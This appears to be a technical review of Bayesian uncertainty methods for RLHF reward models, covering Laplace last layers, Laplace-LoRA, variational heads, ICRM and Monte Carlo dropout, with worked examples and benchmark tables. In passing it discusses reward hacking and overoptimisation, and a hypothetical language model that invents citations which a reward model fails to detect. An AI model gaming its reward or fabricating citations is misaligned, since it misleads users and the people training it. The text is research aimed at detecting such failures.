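Cercola and colleagues give practical reasons for applying the Laplace approximation only to the last layer. The full Hessian is too large to store, and computing it takes a pass over a data set that grows with each round of labelling. In a deep network the curvature can also be negative in some directions, leaving no Gaussian to fit. This cannot happen with a linear head, since every term in H is non-negative and λI is positive. Their head has about 512 parameters, so H has 262,144 entries regardless of the number of comparisons. A Gaussian process, the older Bayesian tool for learning from preferences, needs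 computation that grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. On a ten-dimensional test function, they found that the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while a network with a Laplace last layer completed all 4,000.

### A worked example

Suppose the backbone produces two features, accuracy and politeness. Labellers have judged four pairs. In each pair, response A scored 1 higher than response B on accuracy and the same on politeness, so Δ = (1, 0). The labellers chose A three times and B once. Let λ = 1.

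Politeness never affects a margin, so the MAP value of its weight is 0. The accuracy weight w solves

3 − 4σ(w) − w = 0,

which gives w ≈ 0.505. This weight predicts that A wins 62% of the time and not the observed 75%, because the prior carries about as much weight as the four labels. The curvature along accuracy is 4 × 0.235 + 1 = 1.94, so the standard deviation of the accuracy weight is 1/√1.94 = 0.72. Along politeness the curvature is just λ, and the standard deviation is still 1, the same as in the prior.

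If A leads by 3 on accuracy in a new pair, its margin has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2.2. The plug-in prediction, which uses only the MAP weights, gives A a 0.82 probability of winning, while averaging over the posterior gives about 0.71. As the lead on accuracy grows, the plug-in probability approaches 1, but the averaged probability never exceeds 0.76. That limit is the posterior probability that the accuracy weight is positive, given only three wins out of four.

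The example is small enough for numerical integration to give the exact posterior, which has mean 0.53 and standard deviation 0.74. The Laplace approximation is slightly off in both, but the error hardly changes the predictions.

### Leaving out the weights σ′

Every new label moves w_MAP, which changes every margin and therefore every factor σ′ in the sum. Someone who collects labels one at a time would have to rebuild H after each of them. Das and colleagues keep the factors in the theoretical version of their algorithm, but according to *RewardUQ* they omit them in practice. H is then Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI, and a new comparison just adds its own outer product. The inverse also has a cheap update, the Sherman–Morrison formula:

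H⁻¹ ← H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹Δ)(H⁻¹Δ)ᵀ / (1 + ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ).

With 512 features, the simplified update takes roughly half a million multiplications, while rebuilding the weighted sum for 62,000 comparisons takes about 16 billion. The update also doesn't depend on which response won, so researchers can calculate how much a batch of pairs would narrow the posterior before paying anyone to label it.

The simplified formula gives an overconfident posterior. Since σ′ never exceeds 0.25, the formula counts each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In the worked example, H along accuracy is 5 when it should be 1.94, so the standard deviation falls from 0.72 to 0.45 and the averaged probability for the pair with a lead of 3 rises from 0.71 to 0.76.

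A comparison with a margin of 4 counts for about 57 times too much. If every margin were close to zero, the error would be nearly a constant factor, and wider intervals would fix it. With larger margins, the posterior is most overconfident along directions in which the reward already separates responses strongly. A policy trained on the reward will presumably move in those same directions.

### The uncertainty of a margin

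The head also gives a standard deviation for the reward of a single response, √(φᵀH⁻¹φ). *RewardUQ* uses it to build an interval for each response that extends c standard deviations either side of the reward. It then bounds the preference probability by comparing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other, which is a poor way to measure uncertainty about a comparison.

In the example, two responses with features (3, 0) and (2, 0) have rewards with standard deviations of 2.15 and 1.44, which add up to 3.6. But their feature difference is (1, 0), so the margin has a standard deviation of only 0.72. Most of the error cancels in the subtraction because both rewards depend on the same uncertain accuracy weight. With c = 1, combining the separate reward intervals gives preference probabilities from 0.04 to 0.98, while the margin's own interval gives 0.45 to 0.77.

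The gap can be much bigger. Suppose both responses also have a third feature, equal to 5, that encodes the prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt give no information about its weight, which keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. Each reward then has a standard deviation above 5, and the two add up to more than 10, while the margin's is still 0.72. The extra spread comes from the constant that can be added to all rewards for a prompt without changing any comparison between its responses.

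Adding the two standard deviations never understates the spread of the margin, so separate intervals are cautious, but they make the head look less informative than it is. *RewardUQ* uses c = 0.5 for the linear head and counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. In the example, these intervals run from 0.44 to 2.59 and from 0.29 to 1.73, so they overlap, even though the margin's own interval, 0.15 to 0.86, excludes zero. The missing σ′ factors have the opposite effect, and it's hard to say which error is larger on real data.

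Das and colleagues correctly use the feature difference, ranking candidate pairs by √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ), the standard deviation of the margin. They also prove that, if the reward is linear in the features, the true weights lie with high probability inside an ellipsoid whose shape H determines. Its radius grows with the square root of the number of features, a factor of about 23 for 512 features before any constants. That is far more than c = 0.5, partly because the guarantee must hold for every direction at once, whereas a Bayesian interval for one margin concerns a single direction. So the theorem doesn't show that intervals as narrow as those used in practice are reliable.

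### What the features leave out

All of this takes the features as given. Suppose a language model starts inventing citations, which appeared in none of the labelled pairs, and the backbone represents them as accuracy. Such an answer might have features (1, 0). Its margin over a plain answer at (0, 0) would then be 0.505 with a standard deviation of 0.72, the same as for the labelled pairs, so the head's output wouldn't show that the answer is of a new kind.

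This problem is called feature collapse: a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. The ranking loss doesn't train a backbone to preserve information that doesn't help separate winners from losers in the training pairs, so the features may not show that an input is unusual. If the answer with invented citations had landed at (0, 3), the margin would have had mean 0 and standard deviation 3, which would have made the uncertainty clear. The head can flag a strange input only if the input's features are unusually large or point in a direction that few comparisons cover.

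More labels of the same kind make this worse. With 400 comparisons split in the same 3-to-1 proportion, the margin of the answer with invented citations becomes 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The posterior has narrowed correctly for the weight on the accuracy feature, but the feature measures the wrong thing.

Bayesian REX has the same weakness, but a language-model backbone is trained on far more data than 12 demonstrations, so it probably represents many more distinctions. Whether these include the ones that matter for a given task has to be tested, and can't be determined from the posterior over w.

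### Choosing the backbone and the prior

*RewardUQ* fitted linear heads to frozen backbones from two families. Qwen 3 is a general-purpose language model, used in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen 3 models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Linear heads did much better on the Skywork backbones than on plain Qwen 3, where they did worse than methods that train the whole network. This makes sense, since general language-model training does not specifically encourage a model to represent answer quality in a form that a weighted sum of its features can recover.

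The better backbone makes the posterior harder to interpret. The head's likelihood includes only the comparisons used to fit the head, 62,000 to 273,000 depending on the data set. The 26 million earlier pairs shaped the features φ, which the posterior treats as certain. If those pairs shared some bias, such as a preference for long answers, it is already in φ, and the intervals won't widen because of it.

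The prior precision λ has two effects, which the worked example shows when one varies it.

| λ | MAP accuracy weight | Its standard deviation | Standard deviation of politeness weight | Plug-in probability for a lead of 3 | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 3.16 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

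A small λ lets a few labels change the reward a lot but keeps the uncertainty wide. A large λ gives predictions near 0.5 with narrow intervals, because it holds the reward weights close to zero. With many comparisons, the accuracy column would hardly depend on λ. The politeness column is always 1/√λ, because in any direction without data the reported uncertainty depends only on the λ the researcher chose.

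This makes λ hard to tune. *RewardUQ* tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for each backbone and kept the value that scored best on validation pairs, subject to limits on calibration error. Each value was selected for at least one backbone. But validation pairs from the same source as the training pairs mostly differ in directions the training pairs already cover, where λ matters least, so they give little information about how uncertain the head should be on new kinds of input. A value of λ also does not carry over between backbones, because their features differ in scale, and multiplying every feature by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100.

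The published formulas in *RewardUQ* also put λ on two scales. The MAP fit adds the penalty to the average loss over comparisons, while the Hessian adds λ to a sum over comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the fit corresponds to a prior precision of 620, while the Hessian uses 0.01. A weight that no comparison informs would then have a standard deviation of 0.04 under the prior used in the fit, but 10 in the covariance. If the code follows the formulas, this may be one reason why a multiplier as small as c = 0.5 worked. The Laplace derivation also assumes that w is at the minimum, but the researchers trained the head with a single pass over the data, which might stop short of it.

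Das and colleagues set λ = 1 / (4S²(2 + 2S)²), where S is a bound on the length of the true weight vector, so λ is 1/64 when S = 1. They choose this formula to make their proof work, and in practice nobody knows S.

### Variational last layers

Variational inference is the main alternative to the Laplace step. One picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and adjusts its parameters to maximise

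E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is higher when weights sampled from q explain the labels well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p. The sum is called the evidence lower bound, and the member of the family that maximizes it is the one closest to the true posterior. Laplace uses only the curvature at the peak, whereas the variational fit uses the whole region where q has mass. In the worked example, the best Gaussian q for the accuracy weight has mean 0.53 and standard deviation 0.73, compared with 0.53 and 0.74 for the exact posterior, which is a little better than Laplace. A practical advantage is that q can be trained by gradient descent at the same time as the backbone.

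To reduce the number of parameters, people often make q treat each weight as independent, which can make it too narrow. Suppose labellers see ten pairs in which A leads by 1 on both accuracy and length, Δ = (1, 1), and choose A five times. These labels inform only the sum of the two weights, so under a prior with λ = 1 their difference (scaled to a unit vector) should keep its standard deviation of 1. The best independent Gaussian gives it 0.56, even though no comparison set accuracy against length. A full covariance matrix, as in the Laplace head, avoids this error.

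*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* describes BNRM, a variational last layer. The reward is θ·Φ, where θ holds the response's non-negative factor activations and Φ holds non-negative weights shared by all responses. Both vectors have Gamma priors, which cover only positive values and can put most of their mass near zero, so that few factors are active for any response and few have much weight in the reward. The variational posterior uses Weibull distributions, which are also positive and are easy to sample by transforming a uniform random number. The backbone predicts the Weibull parameters of θ for each response, those of Φ are learned directly, and the whole model is trained together.

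The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma 2B ranked pairs correctly, as a percentage. The first column of scores is for held-out pairs from the training source, Unified Feedback, and the others are for different benchmarks. InfoRM is a reward model that compresses its internal representation to discard irrelevant information.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
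|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 40,000 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 40,000 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| Single network | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| BNRM | 400,000 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |

BNRM's gain over a single network shrinks as the backbone gets stronger. It raises RewardBench accuracy from 75.7% to 79.7% on Gemma 2 with 40,000 pairs, but only from 93.1% to 93.6% on an 8-billion-parameter reward model already near the top of the benchmark. BNRM also relies less on response length. On pairs where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward is 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the single network.

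The evidence from training language models on the reward is weaker. The paper reports that PPO raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 12.15 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 6.57 for a second model. But its baseline averages don't match the individual scores, and recomputing them gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. One question-answering benchmark accounts for 4.9 of the 7.5 points. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of responses, and preferred the PPO-trained Llama model's response 51% of the time and the original model's 31% of the time. The original model had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show that BNRM makes a better reward than an ordinary network would.

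These results measure only accuracy, so they don't test whether the width of the posterior is meaningful. The best weight on the KL terms was 0.00001, which gives some reason to doubt that it is. If the loss averages over comparisons, as is usual, the correct weight for the shared vector Φ is one over the number of comparisons, or 0.000025 with 40,000 of them, so the posterior over Φ is roughly a proper one. But the correct weight for each response's own θ is 1. At 0.00001 the prior barely constrains θ, so the spread of θ, which is supposed to capture noise in people's preferences, can take almost any value that lowers the training loss. My best guess is that BNRM works mainly as a regulariser that favours a few non-negative factors.

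### A conjugate posterior from demonstrations

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, instead place the distribution over z, the probability that response A beats response B in a particular pair. Their model, ICRM, reads a few example comparisons in its prompt along with the pair it has to judge, so a user can change its standard of judgement without retraining it. The head outputs a utility u and a confidence score s for each response, and these define a Beta distribution over z. The mean of this distribution is σ(u_A − u_B), the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and its concentration τ grows with the two confidence scores.

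The Beta distribution is the conjugate prior for a yes-or-no label, so updating it on a label gives another Beta distribution. The training loss is the expected value of −log z for the observed winner plus a weighted KL divergence from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). The weight is 0.1/N in the main version, where N is the number of demonstrations.

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair has one minimum. It is at Beta(1 + 10N, 1), the posterior from a uniform prior after the same response wins 10N times. With eight demonstrations, the mean is 81/82, or 0.988. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would push the probability to 1, so the KL term does keep the margin from growing without bound.

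The same calculation for a pair that labellers disagree about gives a different mean but the same concentration, 10N + 2. In theory, then, τ depends on the number of demonstrations and the chosen KL weight, not on how many training comparisons resembled the pair. It therefore does not measure epistemic uncertainty in the way that the variance from a Laplace head does.

Steering the model with more demonstrations raises its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark, from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model gets 70.2% with none, so the advantage lies almost entirely in adapting to new standards rather than in accuracy on the usual one. When the demonstrations favour the more harmful or less honest response, the model follows them up to 89% of the time.

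Hong and colleagues also report better calibration, but by this they mean that if 30% of the demonstrations have flipped labels, the model should follow the flipped preference on about 30% of new pairs. An ablation on safety comparisons shows that the improvement comes from the KL term. With 32 demonstrations, the average gap between the two percentages is 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts, 0.25 for ICRM without the KL term and 0.10 with it.

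For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Hong and colleagues combine the two outputs into one reward by multiplying the utility by a positive function of the confidence score. A small language model trained on this reward solved 53.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 51.4% when trained on an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checks the final answer. The lead over the ordinary reward model is 12 problems out of 500. A version of ICRM with a KL weight five times as large correlated less with correct answers before training, and the language model trained on it solved only 50.2%.

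The Bradley–Terry model determines the utilities for a prompt only up to an additive constant. Multiplying each utility by its own confidence factor also lets that constant change which response gets the higher reward. For example, two responses with utilities 1 and 2 and confidence factors 3 and 1 get rewards of 3 and 2. Subtracting 2 from both utilities leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but the rewards become −3 and 0, which reverses their order.

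## Laplace approximations over LoRA adapters

A linear head cannot flag an answer with invented citations if the frozen backbone represents it the same way as an accurate answer. Treating every backbone weight as uncertain would fix this, but the covariance matrix would be far too large to store. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise called Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to a few million trainable LoRA weights spread through the network's layers.

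### The adapter

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply a layer's input vector a. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each such matrix W₀ and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices:

h = W₀a + BAa.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Yang and colleagues used, W₀ in an attention layer is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so together they have 65,536 trainable weights, 1/256 as many as W₀. With adapters on the query and value matrices of every attention layer and on the output layer, Yang and colleagues count roughly 6 million trainable weights. A full covariance matrix over these weights would still have about 3.6 × 10¹³ entries.

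### Fitting the posterior

The method starts from an ordinary fine-tuned adapter, so developers can apply it to one they already have. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without weight decay, so their weights maximise the likelihood alone. The method centres the posterior on these weights, although they are not quite the MAP weights for the Gaussian prior it then assumes.

Laplace-LoRA replaces the Hessian, which can be negative in some directions, with the Fisher information. The Fisher information is the expected outer product of the gradient of the log probability with itself, where labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. It is never negative in any direction, so adding λI and inverting always gives a valid covariance.

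Yang and colleagues use Kronecker factors to make the curvature matrix small enough to store. For one example, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The approximation replaces the average of these products with a product of averages. This reduces the curvature of A from about 1.1 billion entries to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for the inputs and an 8 × 8 matrix for the output gradients. The larger matrix is as big as W₀ and would cancel LoRA's memory savings, so they keep only its top ten or so directions and update them with each new vector.

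With ten directions, the data change the covariance of A in at most 8 × 10 = 80 of its 32,768 dimensions. In the others, the posterior is the same as the prior. Dropping the weaker directions makes the posterior too wide, which is the safer error, but it also means λ determines most of the spread.

The approximation also ignores correlations between matrices. Suppose the reward depends on the product of two weights in different layers. Comparisons determine the product, so if one weight is too high, the other must be too low. Treating the weights as independent ignores this cancellation and can double the variance of the reward. Yang and colleagues' adapters have about 130 separate matrices, so in the worst case the standard deviation could be about 11 times too large for pairs like those in the training data.

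**Prior precision.** One way to choose λ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation gives it in closed form:

log P(D) ≈ log P(D | θ_MAP) + log P(θ_MAP) + ½ log |H⁻¹| + constant,

where H is the curvature plus λI. A very small λ spreads the prior so thinly that it gives the fitted weights a low density, and a very large λ makes weights of that size implausible. If the fitted weights and the Fisher information are held fixed, the optimum is where λ times the squared norm of the weights equals the effective number of directions that the data determine. This uses only the training set. The alternative is to hold out some labels and adjust λ by gradient descent until the averaged predictions fit them best.

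**Prediction.** Drawing adapter weights from the Gaussian and running the network with them tends to work poorly. The adapter multiplies B by A, so random errors in the two matrices multiply as well. The usual remedy is to replace the network with its tangent at the fitted weights. For a reward model,

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_MAP(x, y) + g(x, y)ᵀ(θ − θ_MAP),

where g(x, y) is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. The Fisher information is exactly the curvature of this linearised model, so the Gaussian fits it better than it fits the original network. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the prediction has a known mean and variance.

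### The reward case

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied this recipe to reward models by using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The derivation is short. Write m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) for the margin of a comparison and d = g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻) for the difference between the two gradients. The loss is −log σ(m), and differentiating it twice gives

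σ′(m) d dᵀ − (1 − σ(m)) ∇²m.

The last term comes from the network's own curvature. If the winner had been the other response, its coefficient would have been +σ(m) instead of −(1 − σ(m)). Weighted by the model's probabilities for the two labels, these cancel exactly, so the term drops out of the Fisher information. What remains is

H = Σᵢ σ′(mᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI.

This is the formula for the linear head with the feature difference Δ replaced by the gradient difference d. If only the head's weights are trainable, then g = φ and the formulas are identical. Each response has a Gaussian reward with mean r_MAP(x, y) and variance g(x, y)ᵀH⁻¹g(x, y).

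As with the linear head, the variance of the margin is dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the two rewards' gradients. This can be much smaller than the variance of either reward because whatever the gradients have in common cancels.

### Telling apart inputs that share features

The gradient of the reward with respect to A is (Bᵀδ)aᵀ, where a is the layer's full input vector and δ is the gradient at the layer's output. Two responses with the same final features but different activations at an adapted layer therefore usually have different gradients, and can have different variances.

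In the earlier example of the answer with invented citations, suppose the backbone computes its accuracy feature by adding two activations from the layer below, one for correct content and one for the presence of citations. The head's weight on accuracy is 1.1. In 400 labelled pairs, the responses differ by 1 in correct content and not at all in citations, and the more correct one is preferred three times out of four. For simplicity, suppose only the weights on the two activations are uncertain, with λ = 1.

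For example, one new answer might lead a plain answer by 1 in correct content, while another leads it by 1 in invented citations. The backbone maps both to an accuracy of 1, so both have an expected margin of 1.1, and a linear head would report the same standard deviation for both. The adapter posterior gives a standard deviation of 0.11 for the first and 1.1 for the second, because no comparison informed the weight on citations.

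This works only if the adapter can change how the layer uses the activation. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero, and where B stays close to zero, uncertainty about A has almost no effect on the reward. The method also cannot separate two responses if all the adapted layers receive the same activations for both. λ sets the posterior's width in directions the preference data don't constrain, so the 1.1 in the example depends on choosing λ = 1.

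### Costs

Fitting the approximation takes little extra time or memory. Yang and colleagues collected the Kronecker factors ten times during fine-tuning, which added 2% to 14% to the running time and 1% to 4% to the memory use. In practice, developers would need to collect them only once.

Prediction takes more compute with a posterior over adapter weights than with one over a linear head. The linear head's features come from the forward pass that computes the reward, but the adapter posterior also requires a backward pass for every response. With 6 million adapter weights, each gradient takes up about 24 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Best-of-n sampling with 1,000 candidates would require 1,000 backward passes per prompt, and reinforcement learning would require one for every response the policy generates.

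*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026), a benchmark of Bayesian methods for LoRA, measured memory use during prediction on Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Laplace-LoRA used far more memory than any other method, and the amount grew steeply with model size. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, for which Laplace-LoRA needs a gradient for each answer option, so it should need less memory for a reward model with one output.

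The Gaussian also describes only the area around one solution. Another fine-tuning run might find a different reward function that fits the comparisons equally well, but the posterior gives that function almost no probability unless it is near the first solution. A linear head doesn't have this problem, because its loss has a single minimum.

### Calibration on language tasks

Yang and colleagues originally tested the method on common-sense questions with a few possible answers. Their main measure was the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives this error in percentage points for Llama 2 after 5,000 training steps, with λ chosen by marginal likelihood.

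| Method | Winogrande-S | ARC-Easy | Winogrande-M | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned adapter alone | 31.2 | 13.4 | 23.0 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 24.7 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 22.8 | 11.6 | 22.6 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so almost all of the gain was in calibration. A version that treated every weight as independent gave no consistent improvement, which suggests that the correlations within each matrix matter.

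When some labels were held out for tuning, temperature scaling, which divides all the network's outputs by a single fitted number, came close to Laplace-LoRA. The full Laplace version had lower calibration error than temperature scaling on five of six tasks, but its average log-likelihood was at most 0.05 higher. With λ tuned on the held-out labels, the output-layer version beat the full version on three of the six tasks. The gap in the table therefore seems to come more from how λ was set than from making the body of the network uncertain.

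Yang and colleagues also tested an adapter trained on OpenBookQA on four unfamiliar subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error from 34–38 to 16–26 points, but the model was still badly calibrated.

Later results are less favourable. Samplawski and colleagues reran the method on Qwen 3 models, and the table gives the calibration error on ARC-Easy. BLoB is a variational method.

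| Model size (parameters) | Adapter alone | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 8.4 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 3.9 | 1.8 | 31.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 billion | 2.8 | 1.3 | 35.1 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 1.7 | 1.0 | 40.8 | 0.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter model with Laplace-LoRA answered 97.2% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 of the 40.8 points. The rest is underconfidence, so the posterior was far too wide. Setting λ too small or ignoring the correlations between matrices would have this effect, but the benchmark does not isolate the cause. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, so better tuning might help. On Winogrande, where the fine-tuned adapters were much more overconfident, Laplace-LoRA usually improved calibration.

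Temperature scaling is a useful baseline for reward models. Dividing every reward by the same number can correct the average confidence, but it can't change the ranking of responses or single out an unfamiliar one. If a Bayesian method only matches temperature scaling on calibration error, that result doesn't show that its uncertainty is higher on the inputs where it should be.

### Variational and training-free versions

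Several later methods avoid the curvature calculation. BLoB (2024) gives each entry of A its own Gaussian, keeps B as a single matrix, and learns the means and variances during fine-tuning by maximising the evidence lower bound. ScalaBL puts a vector of r numbers between B and A, where r is the LoRA rank, and makes only that vector random. For a matrix with 4,096 input dimensions, a rank-8 adapter needs 8 variances with ScalaBL and 32,768 with BLoB.

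*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to A in an already trained adapter, scaling it so that the noise in BA has the same size in every direction B can reach. A binary search finds the largest noise level that leaves the loss on a set of known examples almost unchanged. The method is simple, but it doesn't account for which input directions the training data covered. At any one layer, the noise in the output depends only on the length of the input vector, so an unfamiliar input gets a wider spread only if its activations are large or the later layers amplify the noise.

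Two methods allow more flexible noise. *BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise to each entry of A in proportion to the entry's size, and a small network predicts the noise level from the input. The average output equals that of the ordinary adapter, so developers can still merge the adapter into W₀ when they don't need uncertainty estimates. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a flexible distribution over a small set of auxiliary matrices, from which it builds A and B.

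In Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark, BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method were the most promising overall and often beat ensembles of ten adapters. Most of these methods need about ten forward passes per prediction, but no gradients. The advantage over plain fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew. For the 8-billion-parameter model on Winogrande, the plain adapter's calibration error fell from 26.4 points with 160 training examples to 5.3 with about 10,000. At that larger size, all the methods performed similarly.

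A model can also have a low calibration error because it has failed to learn the task and is guessing. For example, with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 640 Winogrande examples, BLoB had an error of only 1.6 points, against 40.1 for the plain adapter. But its accuracy on these two-option questions was 50.1%, about what random guessing would give, compared with 57.4% for the plain adapter.

### Use in reward models

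The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues appears to be the only published test of Laplace-LoRA on a reward model. They fitted an adapter to a 70-million-parameter model using labels from a larger reward model, and found that penalising uncertain rewards reduced overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. They did not measure whether the reward intervals were calibrated. *RewardUQ* lists Laplace-LoRA among the available methods but compares only four others: ensembles of small network heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. According to Samplawski and colleagues, the variational methods have mostly been evaluated on the same multiple-choice question sets as the original Laplace-LoRA.

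Yang and colleagues also combine Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble by fitting a posterior around each member. They treat the members' rewards as independent Gaussians, so the variance of the average is the sum of the members' variances divided by n². This formula leaves out the disagreement between members. If three members score a response 0, 2 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.29 for the average. Treating the members as three equally plausible reward functions includes their disagreement and gives 1.7.

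## Monte Carlo dropout as an approximate reward posterior

Monte Carlo dropout needs only forward passes through a single network, whereas Laplace-LoRA needs a backward pass for every response it scores. Many networks are already trained with dropout, which was originally a remedy for overfitting. At every training step, dropout switches off each unit in a layer with probability p, the dropout rate, and usually multiplies the remaining activations by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average activation the same. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times with different random masks, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

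In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed this procedure and gave a Bayesian argument for it. They drew 1,000 masks for their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. But ten draws are too few to estimate a 0.05-VaR, and even a standard deviation from ten draws is typically off by about a quarter.

### The distribution over weights

Switching off unit j in a layer has the same effect as setting column j of the next weight matrix to zero, so a random mask makes the network's weights random. Each column independently equals its fitted value with probability 1 − p and is zero otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani treat this distribution as the variational distribution q, so training should maximise the evidence lower bound.

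Drawing one random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the bound's likelihood term, which is the ordinary dropout loss with its sign reversed. For a Gaussian prior of precision λ, the KL term is approximately λ(1 − p)/2 times the squared norm of the fitted weights, which is weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore a form of approximate variational inference. It approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks random functions in layers.

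Weight decay therefore sets the prior. As with the linear heads, adding it to the average loss makes the prior more precise as the number of comparisons grows.

A Laplace posterior is a single Gaussian around the fitted weights. For a linear head with 512 features, the dropout distribution is a set of 2⁵¹² separate points, each a copy of the fitted head with some features deleted. None of these copies slightly raises or lowers a feature's weight relative to the others.

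Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout on ten regression data sets, and it had a higher held-out log-likelihood than two earlier Bayesian methods on all ten. But they tuned a noise parameter for each data set, which sets part of the width of the predictive interval. The Bradley–Terry model has no such parameter once β is fixed at 1, so these results are weak evidence about dropout in reward models.

### Keeping the mask fixed

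A dropout mask defines a reward function only if every input in a comparison goes through the network with the same mask. Standard dropout layers draw a new mask for each element of a batch, and in a language model for each token, so the programmer has to override this default.

Suppose two responses score 3 and 2 on accuracy, the accuracy weight is 1 and the dropout rate is 0.5. With one mask for the pair, the rewards are either 0 and 0 or 6 and 4, so the margin is 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1. With separate masks, the margin can also be 6 or −4, and the standard deviation is 3.6. Comparing the first response with itself using separate masks would give a standard deviation of 4.2, although the margin is zero under any reward function.

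The same applies to the steps of a trajectory. Suppose two trajectories have 1,000 steps each, one with a feature value of 1 at every step and the other with 0.9. With a single mask, the margin is 0 or 200, with a standard deviation of 100. With a new mask at every step, most of the noise averages out and the standard deviation is 43. But it would be 45 for two identical trajectories with a feature value of 1 at every step, so this standard deviation has little to do with uncertainty about the reward.

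A simple design applies dropout to the last layer of a trajectory network like the one in Bayesian REX. Each mask drops some of the 64 features, and the return is the dot product of the masked weights and the cached feature sum Φ(τ). Because the features are summed before masking, every step gets the same mask. A thousand masks take only 64,000 multiplications per trajectory.

### Dropout on an implicit reward

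The other design has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons directly. Suppose a developer wants the policy π that maximises the average reward minus η times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. The best policy is π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

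r(x, y) = η log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + η log Z(x).

DPO substitutes this expression, the implicit reward, into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts π to reduce the loss. The Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. For example, if η = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of response A by 12 and lowered B's by 8, then A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.88.

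*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) adds dropout to this design and uses the spread in predictions to choose which prompts to send to a labeller. It puts a dropout layer with a rate of 0.05 before the penultimate linear layer and keeps it active during fine-tuning. *RewardUQ* puts the layer directly before the output layer and draws one mask per training pair.

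Once the Z(x) term is left out, the implicit reward can't shift by an arbitrary constant across all responses. If one mask raised the log-ratio of every response by 5, the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. This is an advantage over ordinary reward networks, where such constants can inflate the spread between networks.

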